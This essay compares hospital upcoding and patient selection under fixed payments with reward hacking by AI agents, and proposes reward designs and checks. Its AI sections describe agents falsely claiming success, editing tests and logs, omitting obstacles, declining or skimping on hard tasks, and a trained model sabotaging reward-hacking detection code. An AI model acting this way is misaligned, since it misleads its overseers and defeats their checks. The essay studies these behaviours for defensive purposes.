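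## When the one being rewarded writes the record

Tests that ignore documentation still show whether code runs, as long as nobody tampers with them. A reward loses even this limited value when the party who earns it also supplies the information it is based on. Hospitals routinely write the records that set their own prices, and AI agents often supply the information used to reward them.

### From the patient to the price

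Suppose a woman is admitted to hospital with heart failure. A doctor treats her and writes notes in her chart. After she leaves, a specialist coder translates the chart into standard diagnosis codes. Medicare uses the codes to assign her stay to a diagnosis related group (DRG), which determines the price. If the codes include a major complication, the price is about twice what it would be with no complication, as Gluckman, Spinelli and colleagues note in *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* (2020). Medicare doesn't examine the patient, so it relies on the chart and the codes, which are both written by the hospital's staff.

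Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, describe several ways to raise the price. A coder can legally add an illness that the patient has but a less thorough coder would have left out. When a patient has several illnesses, the coder can change which one counts as the main diagnosis, which Jürges and Köberlein call semi-legal. Adding an illness that the chart doesn't mention is illegal. An auditor who compares the codes with the chart can in principle catch the last two, but if a doctor or nurse falsifies the chart itself, the codes will match it.

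All of these fit the broad definition of upcoding, but the terminology is disputed. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* (Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016) quotes two definitions of "DRG creep". The first, from 1981, describes hospitals deliberately changing what they report to earn more. The second, from the Norwegian agency responsible for DRGs, describes more complete coding.

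Honest coding can still cost the payer money. Suppose the payer pays $10,000 for each case in a category because past cases cost that much on average. If better notes move milder cases that cost $7,000 each into the category, the payer overpays by $3,000 for each of them until it recalculates the price.

### Dafny's study of the 1988 price change

Rising severity in hospital records could mean that patients are sicker or that hospitals are writing more down. Comparing prices with records doesn't show which is true, because Medicare normally raises a price when costs rise. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) avoids this problem by studying a price change unrelated to changes in cost.

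*How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of her working paper, reports that about 40 per cent of DRG codes came in pairs. The upper code in each pair covered patients who were at least 70 or had a complication, and the lower code covered younger patients without complications. Analysts found that patients without complications cost about the same whatever their age, so Medicare dropped the age rule in 1988 and recalculated its prices. On average, prices rose by 11 per cent for the upper codes and fell by 6 per cent for the lower ones.

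Modest changes like these can greatly increase the reward for writing down one more diagnosis. If the two prices in a pair had been $5,000 and $4,000, they would become $5,550 and $3,760. The gap between them would grow by 79 per cent, from $1,000 to $1,790.

Dafny used a 20 per cent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. The price changes affected 43 per cent of admissions, and hospitals responded by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. She estimated in the working paper that this earned them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly.

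Some of the newly recorded complications were probably real. Before 1988, a hospital gained nothing by recording a complication for a 75-year-old, since her age alone put her in the upper code. Once that rule ended, the hospital had a reason to record illnesses it had previously left out. But the rule ended for every pair of codes, so better record-keeping alone would not explain why hospitals upcoded more in the pairs whose price gap had widened more.

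When Medicare raised the price of certain cases, hospitals recorded those cases differently but hardly changed how they treated the patients. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of these patients, kept them longer, operated more often or used more intensive care, although the working paper notes an exception for elective diagnoses. NBER reports that hospitals spent the extra money on care in all categories, so it did reach patients.

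### Larger sums and less certain causes

Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, looked for upcoding in more recent records, covering 37.9 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. Between 2011 and 2019, stays at the highest severity level rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents, an increase of 41 per cent, while the average stay remained at about 4.9 days.

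To estimate how much of the increase came from coding, Crespin and colleagues worked out how hospitals had coded patients of a given age, state of health and length of stay in a base year, then applied that pattern to later patients. The rate would then have reached only 19.4 per 1,000, which leaves about two-thirds of the increase unexplained. Extrapolating from the five states to national spending, they linked the unexplained part to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare.

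Crespin and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, because patients may have become sicker in ways that billing data don't record. The estimate also includes legitimate changes in coding. In 2017, federal agencies issued guidance on how to specify the type of heart failure, and the share of heart failure patients with one such code rose from 2.7 per cent in 2016 to 20.6 per cent in 2019. Electronic records had meanwhile spread from 28 to 96 per cent of hospitals. The paper cites an estimate of about $650 million a year for the fraudulent hospital upcoding that Medicare's error checks detect, so proven fraud is probably a small part of the total. But the paper's measure of patients' health also comes from recorded diagnoses, so if hospitals inflated those too, some upcoding would look like real illness.

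Researchers can compare the record with something the hospital can't easily rewrite, such as whether the patient died. If hospitals move milder cases into the top severity level, the death rate at that level should fall. Gluckman and colleagues examined 62 million hospital stays from 2012 to 2016, in the 20 groups of DRGs that cost the most. The share of patients at the top severity level rose in 15 of the 20. Among the 19 groups with adjusted death rates for that level, the rate fell in eight, held steady in nine and rose in two. Better treatment could also have lowered death rates. The changes in coding added at least $1.2 billion to payments in 2016. They were especially large for heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease. Medicare includes all three in its penalties for readmissions, which gives hospitals another reason to document how ill these patients are.

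The sums are larger still in Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays each private plan a fixed amount per member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded illnesses. Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated in *Upcoding* that members' scores were 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to providers. That would add $60 to $160 to a monthly payment of $1,000. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. An insurer profits from additional diagnoses but needs a doctor to record them, so it has more influence over the record when both belong to the same organisation.

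Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, cites a MedPAC estimate that upcoding cost Medicare $50 billion in 2024. Medicare tries to compensate by cutting all plans' payments by 5.9 per cent. Critics object that a uniform cut takes too much from plans that code conservatively and too little from those that don't.

### German birth weights and Norwegian diagnoses

In 2003 Germany began paying for newborn care by DRG, using eight weight thresholds. A baby recorded at 1,490 grams brought the hospital about €13,500 more than one recorded at 1,510 grams, though both would need almost the same care. Nobody can check the figure later, because babies normally lose about 10 per cent of their weight in the first few days.

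True birth weights vary smoothly, so about as many babies should fall just above any threshold as just below it. In 2008, German hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519 grams. Jürges and Köberlein estimate that hospitals placed at least 12,000 babies in too low a weight class between 2003 and 2010, which earned them about €114 million. The number of these babies per year rose from 562 to 2,012.

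Two comparisons make other explanations unlikely. The pattern did not develop at weights that had no effect on payment, such as 1,100 and 1,300 grams, or among stillborn babies, whose recorded weight does not change what a hospital earns.

Staff falsified weights selectively. They were less likely to do it for babies with a poor chance of survival, which makes financial sense because the hospital received only about €3,000 for a baby who died within days, whatever its weight. They were more likely to do it for babies who would probably need a long stay. A hospital interested only in revenue would have no reason to favor these babies, because the price difference was the same however long the baby stayed. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that staff found it easier to cheat when this brought the payment closer to the real cost of the baby's care.

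The false weights do not seem to have affected care. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann examined all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that babies recorded just below a threshold did not receive more or better care because of it. The threshold for artificial ventilation is more dangerous. For some babies, going from 120 to 121 hours can add about €20,000 to the payment, and a hospital that really provides the extra hour raises the risk of a serious infection.

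In Norway, by contrast, changes in price barely affected coding. Anthun and colleagues studied 3.2 million stays at 26 hospitals from 1999 to 2008, using 76 pairs of DRGs like the ones in Dafny's study. They measured price gaps in "DRG points", each worth roughly the cost of an average patient. When the gap in a pair widened by a full point from one year to the next, the share of patients in the complicated category rose by 0.4 percentage points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

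Norwegian hospitals may still have upcoded. Pairs with a price gap one point larger had a complicated share 14.2 percentage points higher, though their patients may also have differed in how ill they were. In non-surgical pairs, where coders have more room for judgment, widening the gap by one point raised the complicated share by 5.1 percentage points. But actual price changes were typically about 0.09 points, so even there the effect was less than half a percentage point.

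Complicated cases also became much more common overall, especially before 2003. Norway had introduced payment by DRG in 1997, and Anthun and colleagues suspect that within a few years hospitals were recording most of the extra diagnoses they could justify. A later Norwegian study, *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, found indirect traces of upcoding but only a very small effect of price, and none in the last five years of its data.

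The size of the gain probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Moving a Norwegian patient to the complicated category earned a hospital about €1,000 on average, compared with €13,500 for a few grams in Germany. Norwegian hospitals also got only 40 to 60 per cent of their funding by DRG, and most were public, so no owner could keep the gain. Public ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because a study cited by Anthun and colleagues linked price gaps to upcoding in Portugal's national health service.

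Researchers could also detect the German practice much more easily. They knew how birth weights are distributed when they are recorded honestly, but nobody knows how many Norwegian patients truly had a complication.

### What an agent can write

The AI counterpart of the hospital chart is any input to the reward that the agent can write or alter. The simplest example is a claim of success, such as a closing message that the fault is fixed. Status reports also count if a grader uses them to judge how well the work is going, and so do tests and logs if the agent can edit them or the files they depend on.

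*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels. At the first, a model exaggerates surface features that graders tend to like, such as length or politeness. At the second, it makes up reasoning or takes shortcuts that a check of the final answer can't detect. At the third, it exploits a particular judge's blind spots, and at the fourth, it alters the tests, logs or other channels people use to observe it. The fourth level is the closest to falsifying a chart, because a grader who checks the agent's claims against an altered log will find that they match.

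The distinctions between kinds of upcoding also apply to AI agents. An agent that starts listing the tests it ran is documenting its work better. One that lists the tests that passed but leaves out those it skipped is closer to aggressive coding, and one that reports tests it never ran is lying.

The effect of training on claims is predictable. Suppose an agent attempts a repair eight times. It succeeds and reports success twice, fails but reports success twice, and fails and admits it four times. The table shows the advantage each kind of attempt gets under three rewards.

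| Reward | Success | Failure reported as success | Failure admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for claiming success | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 for passing an independent check | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| The same check, but −1 for a false claim | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Rewarding an agent for claiming success reinforces lying as much as succeeding, and it discourages honest reports of failure. Subtracting the average reward doesn't help, for the same reason Medicare's uniform cut doesn't. As false claims become more common, the average rises and the reward for honestly reporting failure falls further below it.

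An independent check of the result removes the reward for lying, but a lie and an honest admission of failure still get the same score. To teach honest reporting, the developer has to check the report as well as the result and score a false claim below an admitted failure.

A small reward for claiming success may still do harm. Norwegian hospitals hardly responded to small price changes, but many training methods, including the one Zhao and colleagues used for their video editor, divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts fail the main check and four of them earn a bonus of 0.05 for claiming success. The average and standard deviation are both 0.025, so the false claims get an advantage of +1 and the honest reports get −1. A bonus of 5 would have the same effect.

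### How often agents game automatic checks

The measured rate of reward hacking varies widely with the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 per cent of its attempts on one large set of tasks and in about 30 per cent on a set of AI research tasks. On the research tasks, the model could usually see the code that calculated its score, which may explain some of the difference.

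*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measured gaming directly. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version. When the researchers hid the tests from the agents, gaming fell almost to zero. They designed the tasks to tempt a model, so the 76 per cent is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work. The drop after hiding the tests is more useful to a developer, because it required changing only the agent's access.

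Both studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and neither looked at how gaming affects a model's other behaviour. Anthropic's researchers examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to game tests, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training that they knew it could game. As it learned to game them, its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tasks. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

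After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some agent tasks. Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still gamed them, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Apparently, gaming the tests had led to wider bad behaviour because the model treated it as forbidden.

The health evidence gave no reason to expect this. After 1988, hospitals changed their records but treated the affected patients much as before, and the German hospitals that falsified birth weights cared for the babies no differently. A developer who assumes that falsifying records will likewise leave the rest of an agent's conduct unchanged could be badly wrong, although Anthropic's researchers deliberately set up conditions in which the model would learn to cheat.

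Leaving something out can also be misreporting. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This result doesn't establish that rewards caused the omissions. But an agent gets no credit for mentioning a missing file if only the finished work is checked, and a grader who reads the report may even mark the agent down for it.

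### An experiment with paid claims

Su (November 2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested what happens when an agent earns a bonus for reporting success. Su compared four arrangements, each over 20 runs of 3,000 tasks:

| Arrangement | True success | False claims | Net gain to the person paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for claimed success, unchecked | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
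| Bonus with checking | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Checking, earned permissions and a choice of model for each task | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

The unverified bonus did not change results, and it turned a gain into a loss. Su concludes that such a bonus pays for claims rather than work.

However, the agents in this experiment were simulated without a language model, and Su wrote the formulas that determined how hard they worked and when they lied. On tasks where an agent reported its own result, it tried to make a false claim about 82 per cent of the time if nobody checked, whatever the bonus. The formula for effort also gave the bonus little weight when false claims were likely to go undetected. The results therefore follow from these assumptions and provide no evidence that real agents behave this way.

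Su also separately tested two real language models on 60 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions from documents. In half of the 240 attempts, the instructions said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. The smaller model's true success rate fell from 90.0 to 86.7 per cent under this pressure, a difference that could easily be chance. It made one false claim in 60 attempts with the pressure and none without it. When Su gave valuable tasks to the stronger model and allowed a second try after a failure, every attempt succeeded under either set of instructions.

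Those results are reassuring about short tasks with an outside check, but they don't show that rewarding claims is safe. Promising a bonus in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but rewarding the model in training does. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded for claiming success and the other for passing an independent check, and compare how often each one lies.

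### Who controls each input

Before training an agent, a developer can list everything that affects the reward and write down who controls it. For the software repair agent, the list might look like this:

| Input to the reward | Who controls it | How the agent could change it | A safer source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the fault is fixed | The agent | By writing it | A check of the repaired software |
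| Test results | The developer, unless the agent can edit the tests | By changing the tests or files they rely on | A clean copy of the tests, run where the agent has no access |
| Difficulty of the task | Whoever rates it | By exaggerating, if it rates its own tasks | A rating made before the agent starts |
| Log of commands | The software that runs the agent | By editing the log, if it has access | A log stored out of the agent's reach |
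| Another model's grade | The grading model and whoever supplies its evidence | By choosing what to report | The changed files and the full log |

The difficulty rating is the closest match to a DRG code. If an agent gets more reward for hard tasks and decides which tasks are hard, it is in the same position as a hospital deciding whether a patient has a complication.

The list has to trace each piece of information to its source. A German hospital's scales could be accurate and the recorded weight still false, because a person wrote the number down. Similarly, an unaltered test program can give a false result if it reads its expected answers from a file the agent can edit. The agent also writes its final answer, but that does no harm if the developer compares it with a key the agent can't access.

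The agent will still have to supply some inputs, because only it can say why it chose one repair over another. The developer can keep such statements for human readers and leave them out of the reward. If they have to count, Dowd's proposal for Medicare is a useful model. He would have it pay private plans only for illnesses that a doctor treated or that made treatment more expensive, rather than for every recorded illness. He cites research in which 36 to 47 per cent of the risk scores from questionnaires and chart reviews had no link to greater use of care. Similarly, a developer could count an agent's claim to have tested a repair only if the log contains the test.

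During training, the method that exposed manipulation in the German birth weights can reveal problems the list missed. Suppose a code-reviewing agent gets a bonus for reporting that it read at least 50 files. The developer can plot the reported numbers and look for a pile-up at 50 and 51, with few reports of 48 or 49 and no similar pattern around 40 or 60. A pile-up shows that the agent is responding to the threshold. The developer can then check the log of opened files to see whether the agent is reading more or only reporting more.

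## When easy cases are chosen over hard ones

A hospital can also raise its profit without misreporting anything, by choosing patients who cost less to treat than it is paid and avoiding those who cost more. An AI agent, or the company that sells it, can likewise improve the agent's success rate by avoiding hard tasks.

### One price for unequal cases

Say a hospital receives $14,000 for every patient in a category. A third of these patients cost it $10,000 to treat, a third $14,000 and a third $18,000. If it treats them all, it breaks even. If it avoids the most expensive third, it makes an average of $2,000 on each of the others. To make that much per patient while treating everyone, it would have to cut its costs by 14 per cent.

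Economists have names for three responses to this incentive. Creaming is giving mildly ill patients more services than they need, which helps attract them. Skimping is giving severely ill patients fewer than they need. Dumping is avoiding severely ill patients. In the usual model, a hospital paid a fixed price creams the mild cases and skimps on the severe ones, and any hospital that dumps some severe cases also skimps on those it keeps. A hospital reimbursed for its costs gives all patients more services than they need.

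*Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers* (Newhouse, 1996) describes a trade-off payers face between efficient production and selection. Efficient production means treating a patient's problem at the lowest cost for a given quality. Selection means exploiting differences between patients that the price ignores. A fixed price encourages both, because the provider keeps the savings whether they come from better methods or cheaper patients. Fee-for-service gives providers little reason to avoid the sick, but it is wasteful. Newhouse cites research on three common procedures under fee-for-service, in which a sixth to a third of the operations did not help the patient or caused harm.

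He argued that the best payment probably lies between the two:

payment = s × fixed price + (1 − s) × actual cost

With s at 0.5, the hospital receives $16,000 for the $18,000 patient, so it loses $2,000 instead of $4,000. But it keeps only $500 of every $1,000 it saves.

Selection can be hard to see. A health plan that has to accept everyone who applies can still favour cheaper members by employing few cancer specialists and many paediatricians, because families with children are cheap to insure. Newhouse reports a study of 98 private plans that Medicare patients could join in the mid-1980s. In the year before joining, their members spent 23 per cent less than people who stayed in traditional Medicare, after adjustment for age, sex and several other factors. Medicare paid these plans 95 per cent of the average local cost, so they could profit without treating anybody more efficiently.

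Newhouse's own research found only modest selection of easier patients by hospitals after the 1983 reform. He suggests this was because Medicare's prices mostly exceeded hospitals' costs at the time and hospitals had many empty beds. Selection should be worse where the price leaves little or no margin over cost and the provider has no spare capacity.

### Adjusting the price for difficulty

The obvious remedy is risk adjustment, which means changing the price of a case according to how difficult it is expected to be. If the payer in the example paid $10,000, $14,000 and $18,000 for the three kinds of patient, the hospital would gain nothing by avoiding any of them. But the payer has to predict those costs. Each patient's actual cost has three parts:

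cost = the formula's prediction + what only the provider can foresee + chance

Risk adjustment covers the differences between patients that the payer can foresee, and nobody can select on chance. Providers profit from selection by using the differences that they can foresee but the payer can't. That profit disappears only if the payer can foresee as much as the provider.

In the research that Newhouse reviewed, about 20 to 25 per cent of the variation in people's annual medical spending was predictable, and age and sex explained only about 1 per cent. The best predictor was usually how much care a person had used before. But paying a plan more for patients who used more care last year gives it less reason to economize this year. Diagnoses also help predict spending, but Newhouse warned that "data used for payment may be corrupted absolutely", and providers, who record the diagnoses, could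 again upcode them.

Risk adjustment can also change how insurers select members. In 2004, Medicare began adjusting its payments to private plans by members' risk scores. Brown, Duggan and colleagues found in *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* that the plans then selected less on characteristics in the formula and more on characteristics outside it. They enrolled people with higher scores whose costs were low for those scores, and overpayments rose.

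This happened because costs vary more among sicker people. If people with a predicted cost of $5,000 actually cost between $4,000 and $6,000, a plan can gain at most $1,000 per person by picking the cheapest. If people with a predicted cost of $20,000 actually cost between $10,000 and $30,000, it can gain up to $10,000. Brown and colleagues estimated the extra payments at $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8 per cent of all Medicare spending.

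The problem has persisted. According to USC Schaeffer Center's *MA Enrolls Lower-Spending People Leading to Large Overpayments*, people who moved to private plans had been spending less than others with similar risk factors, and overpayments in 2023 came to $75 billion or more, while MedPAC had estimated $27 billion. This can happen even if plans don't seek these people out. Newhouse points out that someone with a chronic illness often already has several doctors and is reluctant to join a plan that doesn't include them all.

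### The New Jersey bonuses

Doctors can find low-cost patients even within narrow categories, as a bonus programme in New Jersey showed. Twelve hospitals began paying doctors in July 2009 to reduce the cost of treating Medicare patients, and the programme expanded to 23 in 2013. Alexander (2020) examined both stages in *How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*

The programme grouped patients by diagnosis and four levels of severity, and set a maximum bonus for each group. Using statewide costs from before the programme, the organisers found the cost that a quarter of patients in each group fell below, and set the maximum at a tenth of the average distance from that figure. Doctors received more of the maximum the further a patient's hospital costs fell below a benchmark from before the programme, and paid no penalty for expensive patients. The maximum averaged $444 for non-surgical patients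 and $702 for surgical ones. Doctors also still collected their usual Medicare fees.

This rule offered the largest bonuses for conditions whose costs varied most, on the theory that variation is a sign of waste. But costs also vary because some patients are sicker than others. Where sickness explained the variation, the rule offered the largest bonuses for the conditions in which low-cost patients were easiest to find.

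Only patients admitted to a participating hospital counted. A doctor could therefore earn more by treating patients more cheaply, by admitting healthier ones, or by sending healthier ones to a participating hospital. Doctors could often do the last of these because the average doctor worked at two hospitals. The rules did not allow total admissions to rise.

Alexander used records of about 1.2 million non-surgical and 530,000 surgical admissions from 2006 to 2013. She compared the same doctors' patients at participating and other hospitals, before and after the bonuses began:

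outcome = β × (1 if the bonus applied, 0 if not) + patient characteristics + separate terms for each doctor, hospital and quarter

β is the effect of the bonus. When the outcome was patients' health, she did not control for their characteristics, because she wanted to see whether the mix of patients had changed. She measured health by the Charlson index, which weights 17 conditions by how likely they are to kill. She counted only conditions recorded at a patient's earlier hospital visits, so doctors could not change the index by how they described the current illness.

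The bonuses lowered the average index for non-surgical patients by 0.09, from a typical value of 2.67. This change is small, but Alexander cites data from seven countries in which a fall of 0.1 is associated with 3 to 6 per cent fewer deaths in hospital. The effect was the same size among patients of the same type, so doctors were finding healthier patients within the categories meant to adjust for risk.

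They did this in two ways. First, they must have changed whom they admitted, because the emergency patients they admitted were healthier than before, and a doctor can't send a patient who is already in one hospital's emergency room to another hospital. Second, they seem to have sent healthier patients to participating hospitals. Alexander found that non-emergency patients with conditions that nearly always lead to admission were also healthier than before at those hospitals, although this estimate is less precise. She found little change among surgical patients, perhaps because doctors have less choice about whether to admit them. The recorded severity of illness did not change, so upcoding does not explain the results.

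For patients of similar health, the bonuses did not significantly reduce costs, length of stay or the use of scans. The estimated cost of a non-surgical stay, which averaged $9,360, was $335 higher with the bonus, though the margin of error includes a saving of about $400. This comparison would miss any savings from doctors becoming more economical at every hospital where they worked, so Alexander also compared doctors by the share of their earlier patients they had treated at participating hospitals. Doctors with a larger share had slightly higher average costs.

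The hospitals reported a great success. A trade newsletter's article, *Gainsharing program alters physician behavior* (2014), put their savings at $113 million, against $19 million in bonuses. An official at the state hospital association told the newsletter that the severity levels had reassured doctors who feared comparison with colleagues whose patients were less ill. A federal health agency also reported that the cost of each admission had fallen by 8 per cent. That figure came from comparing participating hospitals with their own past. Alexander repeated the exercise for non-surgical patients in the first stage and then improved it one step at a time:

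| Comparison | Estimated change in cost per stay |
|---|---|
| Participating hospitals, before and after | −$420 |
| The same, adjusted for patients' health | −$578 |
| Other hospitals added for comparison | +$588 |
| Each doctor also compared with his or her own record | +$616 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero once the calculation accounts for similarities among patients of the same hospital. Alexander blames the false success on doctors' gaming. Her figures suggest that the lack of a comparison group mattered more, because the saving became a loss when she added other hospitals for comparison, while adjusting for patients' health had made the saving look larger. However, her health measures are incomplete, so they may understate how much selection contributed.

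### Report cards and voluntary bundles

Health care providers can favor easier cases even without a bonus for doing so. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on how patients fared after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national Medicare data to study the effects. Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes as possibly better equipped for complex cases. Overall, care became more expensive and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest.

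Dranove and colleagues limit this conclusion to the short run, and Alexander cites a later study by Jonathan Kolstad that found little selection in response to report cards. Still, their result suggests that rewarding outcomes can hurt patients if surgeons are free to avoid hard cases, even when the report cards record deaths and recoveries accurately.

A provider may also be able to choose whether to join a payment scheme at all. Medicare's bundle for joint replacements was compulsory in the chosen areas for its first two years. Medicare then made it voluntary in half of them, and about three-quarters of the hospitals there left. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, used the compulsory years to work out which hospitals stayed. What a hospital gains from each episode is roughly

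gain = (bundle price − usual spending) + reduction in spending

Einav and colleagues call it "selection on levels" when a hospital joins because its usual spending is already below the price, and "selection on slopes" when it joins because it can reduce its spending a lot. Medicare wants hospitals that can reduce their spending, but it also pays those that were already below the price, even if they change nothing.

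Both kinds were more likely to stay, but levels mattered much more. Usual spending averaged about $25,000 per episode, with a standard deviation of about $5,000 across hospitals, and the prices reflected little of this variation. The average reduction under the bundle was $250. A hospital that usually spent $2,000 less than its price could therefore make $2,000 per episode without changing anything, eight times what it would gain by matching the average reduction.

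Einav and colleagues estimate that voluntary participation left society slightly better off than the ordinary payment system, despite needless payments to hospitals. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives* examines another voluntary Medicare programme and finds that hospitals drawn in by a favourable payment formula saved more than the average participant. But a payer who looks only at the volunteers can't tell how much of their success they would have had anyway.

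The mix of patients did not change while the joint-replacement bundle was compulsory. Joint-replacement patients may be hard to sort by cost, and there had also been little sorting among New Jersey's surgical patients. Because the bundle was compulsory, hospitals with high spending could not leave. In the second stage of the New Jersey programme, Medicare's requirement for guaranteed savings deterred seven of the 20 or more interested hospitals.

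### Tasks an agent declines or leaves half done

In AI, the agent, the training algorithm and the vendor can each favour some tasks over others.

An agent can choose easy cases over hard ones if its reward lets it decline. The scheme in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, for example, gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". If an agent makes eight attempts at a task it can't yet do, declining in two and failing in six for a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.125. Declining then gets an advantage of +0.375 and trying gets −0.125. Training therefore teaches the agent to decline the task, possibly before it has had a chance to learn it.

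A developer can use risk adjustment by giving a larger reward for success on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time, a reward of 3 makes trying worth 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for declining. At a 2 per cent success rate, the reward would have to exceed 25. Rewards that large would give the agent a strong reason to favour any task that the developer had rated as harder than it is.

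Skimping is possible whenever the agent can earn part of the reward by doing part of the work. A software repair might have ten tests, a reward equal to the share that pass, and a deduction of 0.003 for each step. If one difficult test needs 40 more steps, passing it adds 0.10 to the reward but the extra steps subtract 0.12, so training discourages the agent from trying. Partial credit can also be generous. On the shot-selection tasks in Zhao and colleagues' video-editing work, an agent that returned every candidate shot without choosing among them would have scored 0.478, more than half of the 0.821 that their agent reached after outcome-only training.

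A developer can prevent this by giving no reward until all ten tests pass. But full successes are rarer than partial ones, so the agent is more likely to learn nothing from the task.

### Tasks that training skips

The common training method that compares several attempts at the same task, called group-relative training, learns nothing when they all fail or all succeed. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G attempts consists entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^G, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out. For groups of eight, this gives:

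| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 80% | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 98% | 0% | 85% | 15% |

Training therefore concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that tasks are productive at success rates of about 18 to 82 per cent, where at least four in five groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. Skipping the easiest tasks does little harm because the agent can already do them, but skipping the hardest leaves it unable to do them, and the average score can hide this. For example, if half the tasks have a 50 per cent success rate and half have 2 per cent, the average is 26 per cent. Raising the first half to 90 per cent brings the average to 46 per cent with no progress on the second half.

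When AI training favors easy tasks, nobody profits the way a hospital profits from avoiding sick patients, so raising the reward for hard tasks doesn't correct the problem. If the reward for success on a hard task is 10 instead of 1, eight failed attempts still all receive zero. Even when one attempt succeeds, methods that divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards cancel out the increase.

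The failures may still contain useful information. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one programming problem. Four used up their text allowance without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed try. The other three ran code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a program with a faulty design. These attempts went wrong in different ways, but group-relative training treats them alike and usually discards them. The paper's method instead shows a copy of the model what went wrong and uses that copy as a teacher.

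Some developers skip such tasks to save computing. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) calls tasks that a model always fails or always solves "mathematically redundant" and argues for leaving them out. That is reasonable for a single update, but success rates change during training. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, in a group of 16 attempts at a task, all 16 fail 18.5 per cent of the time when the success rate is 10 per cent, but only 2.8 per cent of the time when it is 20 per cent. A developer who drops a task early and never retries it may miss the point at which the agent could have started to learn it.

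The practical harm from skipping tasks is less clear. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance. Part of that correlation holds by definition, since a worse model fails more often.

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts at hard tasks. If a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, making 64 attempts instead of eight cuts the chance that they all fail from 85 to 27 per cent, but takes eight times the computing. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) proposes a method that uses less computing. It gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusts the length of that beginning until the model succeeds about half the time. This made many previously hopeless problems usable for training. The method requires a correct solution, and for an agent the developer also has to recreate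 the files and tools as they would be at the point where the agent takes over. Other developers change the mix of tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that shifts training towards tasks on which the model is improving too slowly, which substantially raised performance on the worst ones.

### Tasks a vendor selects

A company that sells an agent has a financial reason to choose tasks, so it resembles a hospital more closely than the agent does. Consider a vendor that charges $1 for every customer enquiry its agent resolves, and a client with 1,000 enquiries:

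| Type of enquiry | Number | Share resolved | Computing cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 90% | $0.20 |
| Hard | 300 | 30% | $2.00 |

If the agent takes every enquiry, it resolves 720 and the vendor loses $20. If it passes the hard ones to the client's staff, it resolves 630 and the vendor makes $490. The vendor can also advertise a 90 per cent resolution rate instead of 72 per cent, although the agent resolves only 63 per cent of all enquiries. Passing on the hard ones may suit the client if staff handle them better. But the client should know that it is paying for an agent that does the easy part of the job, and should compare the price with what easy enquiries cost to answer by hand.

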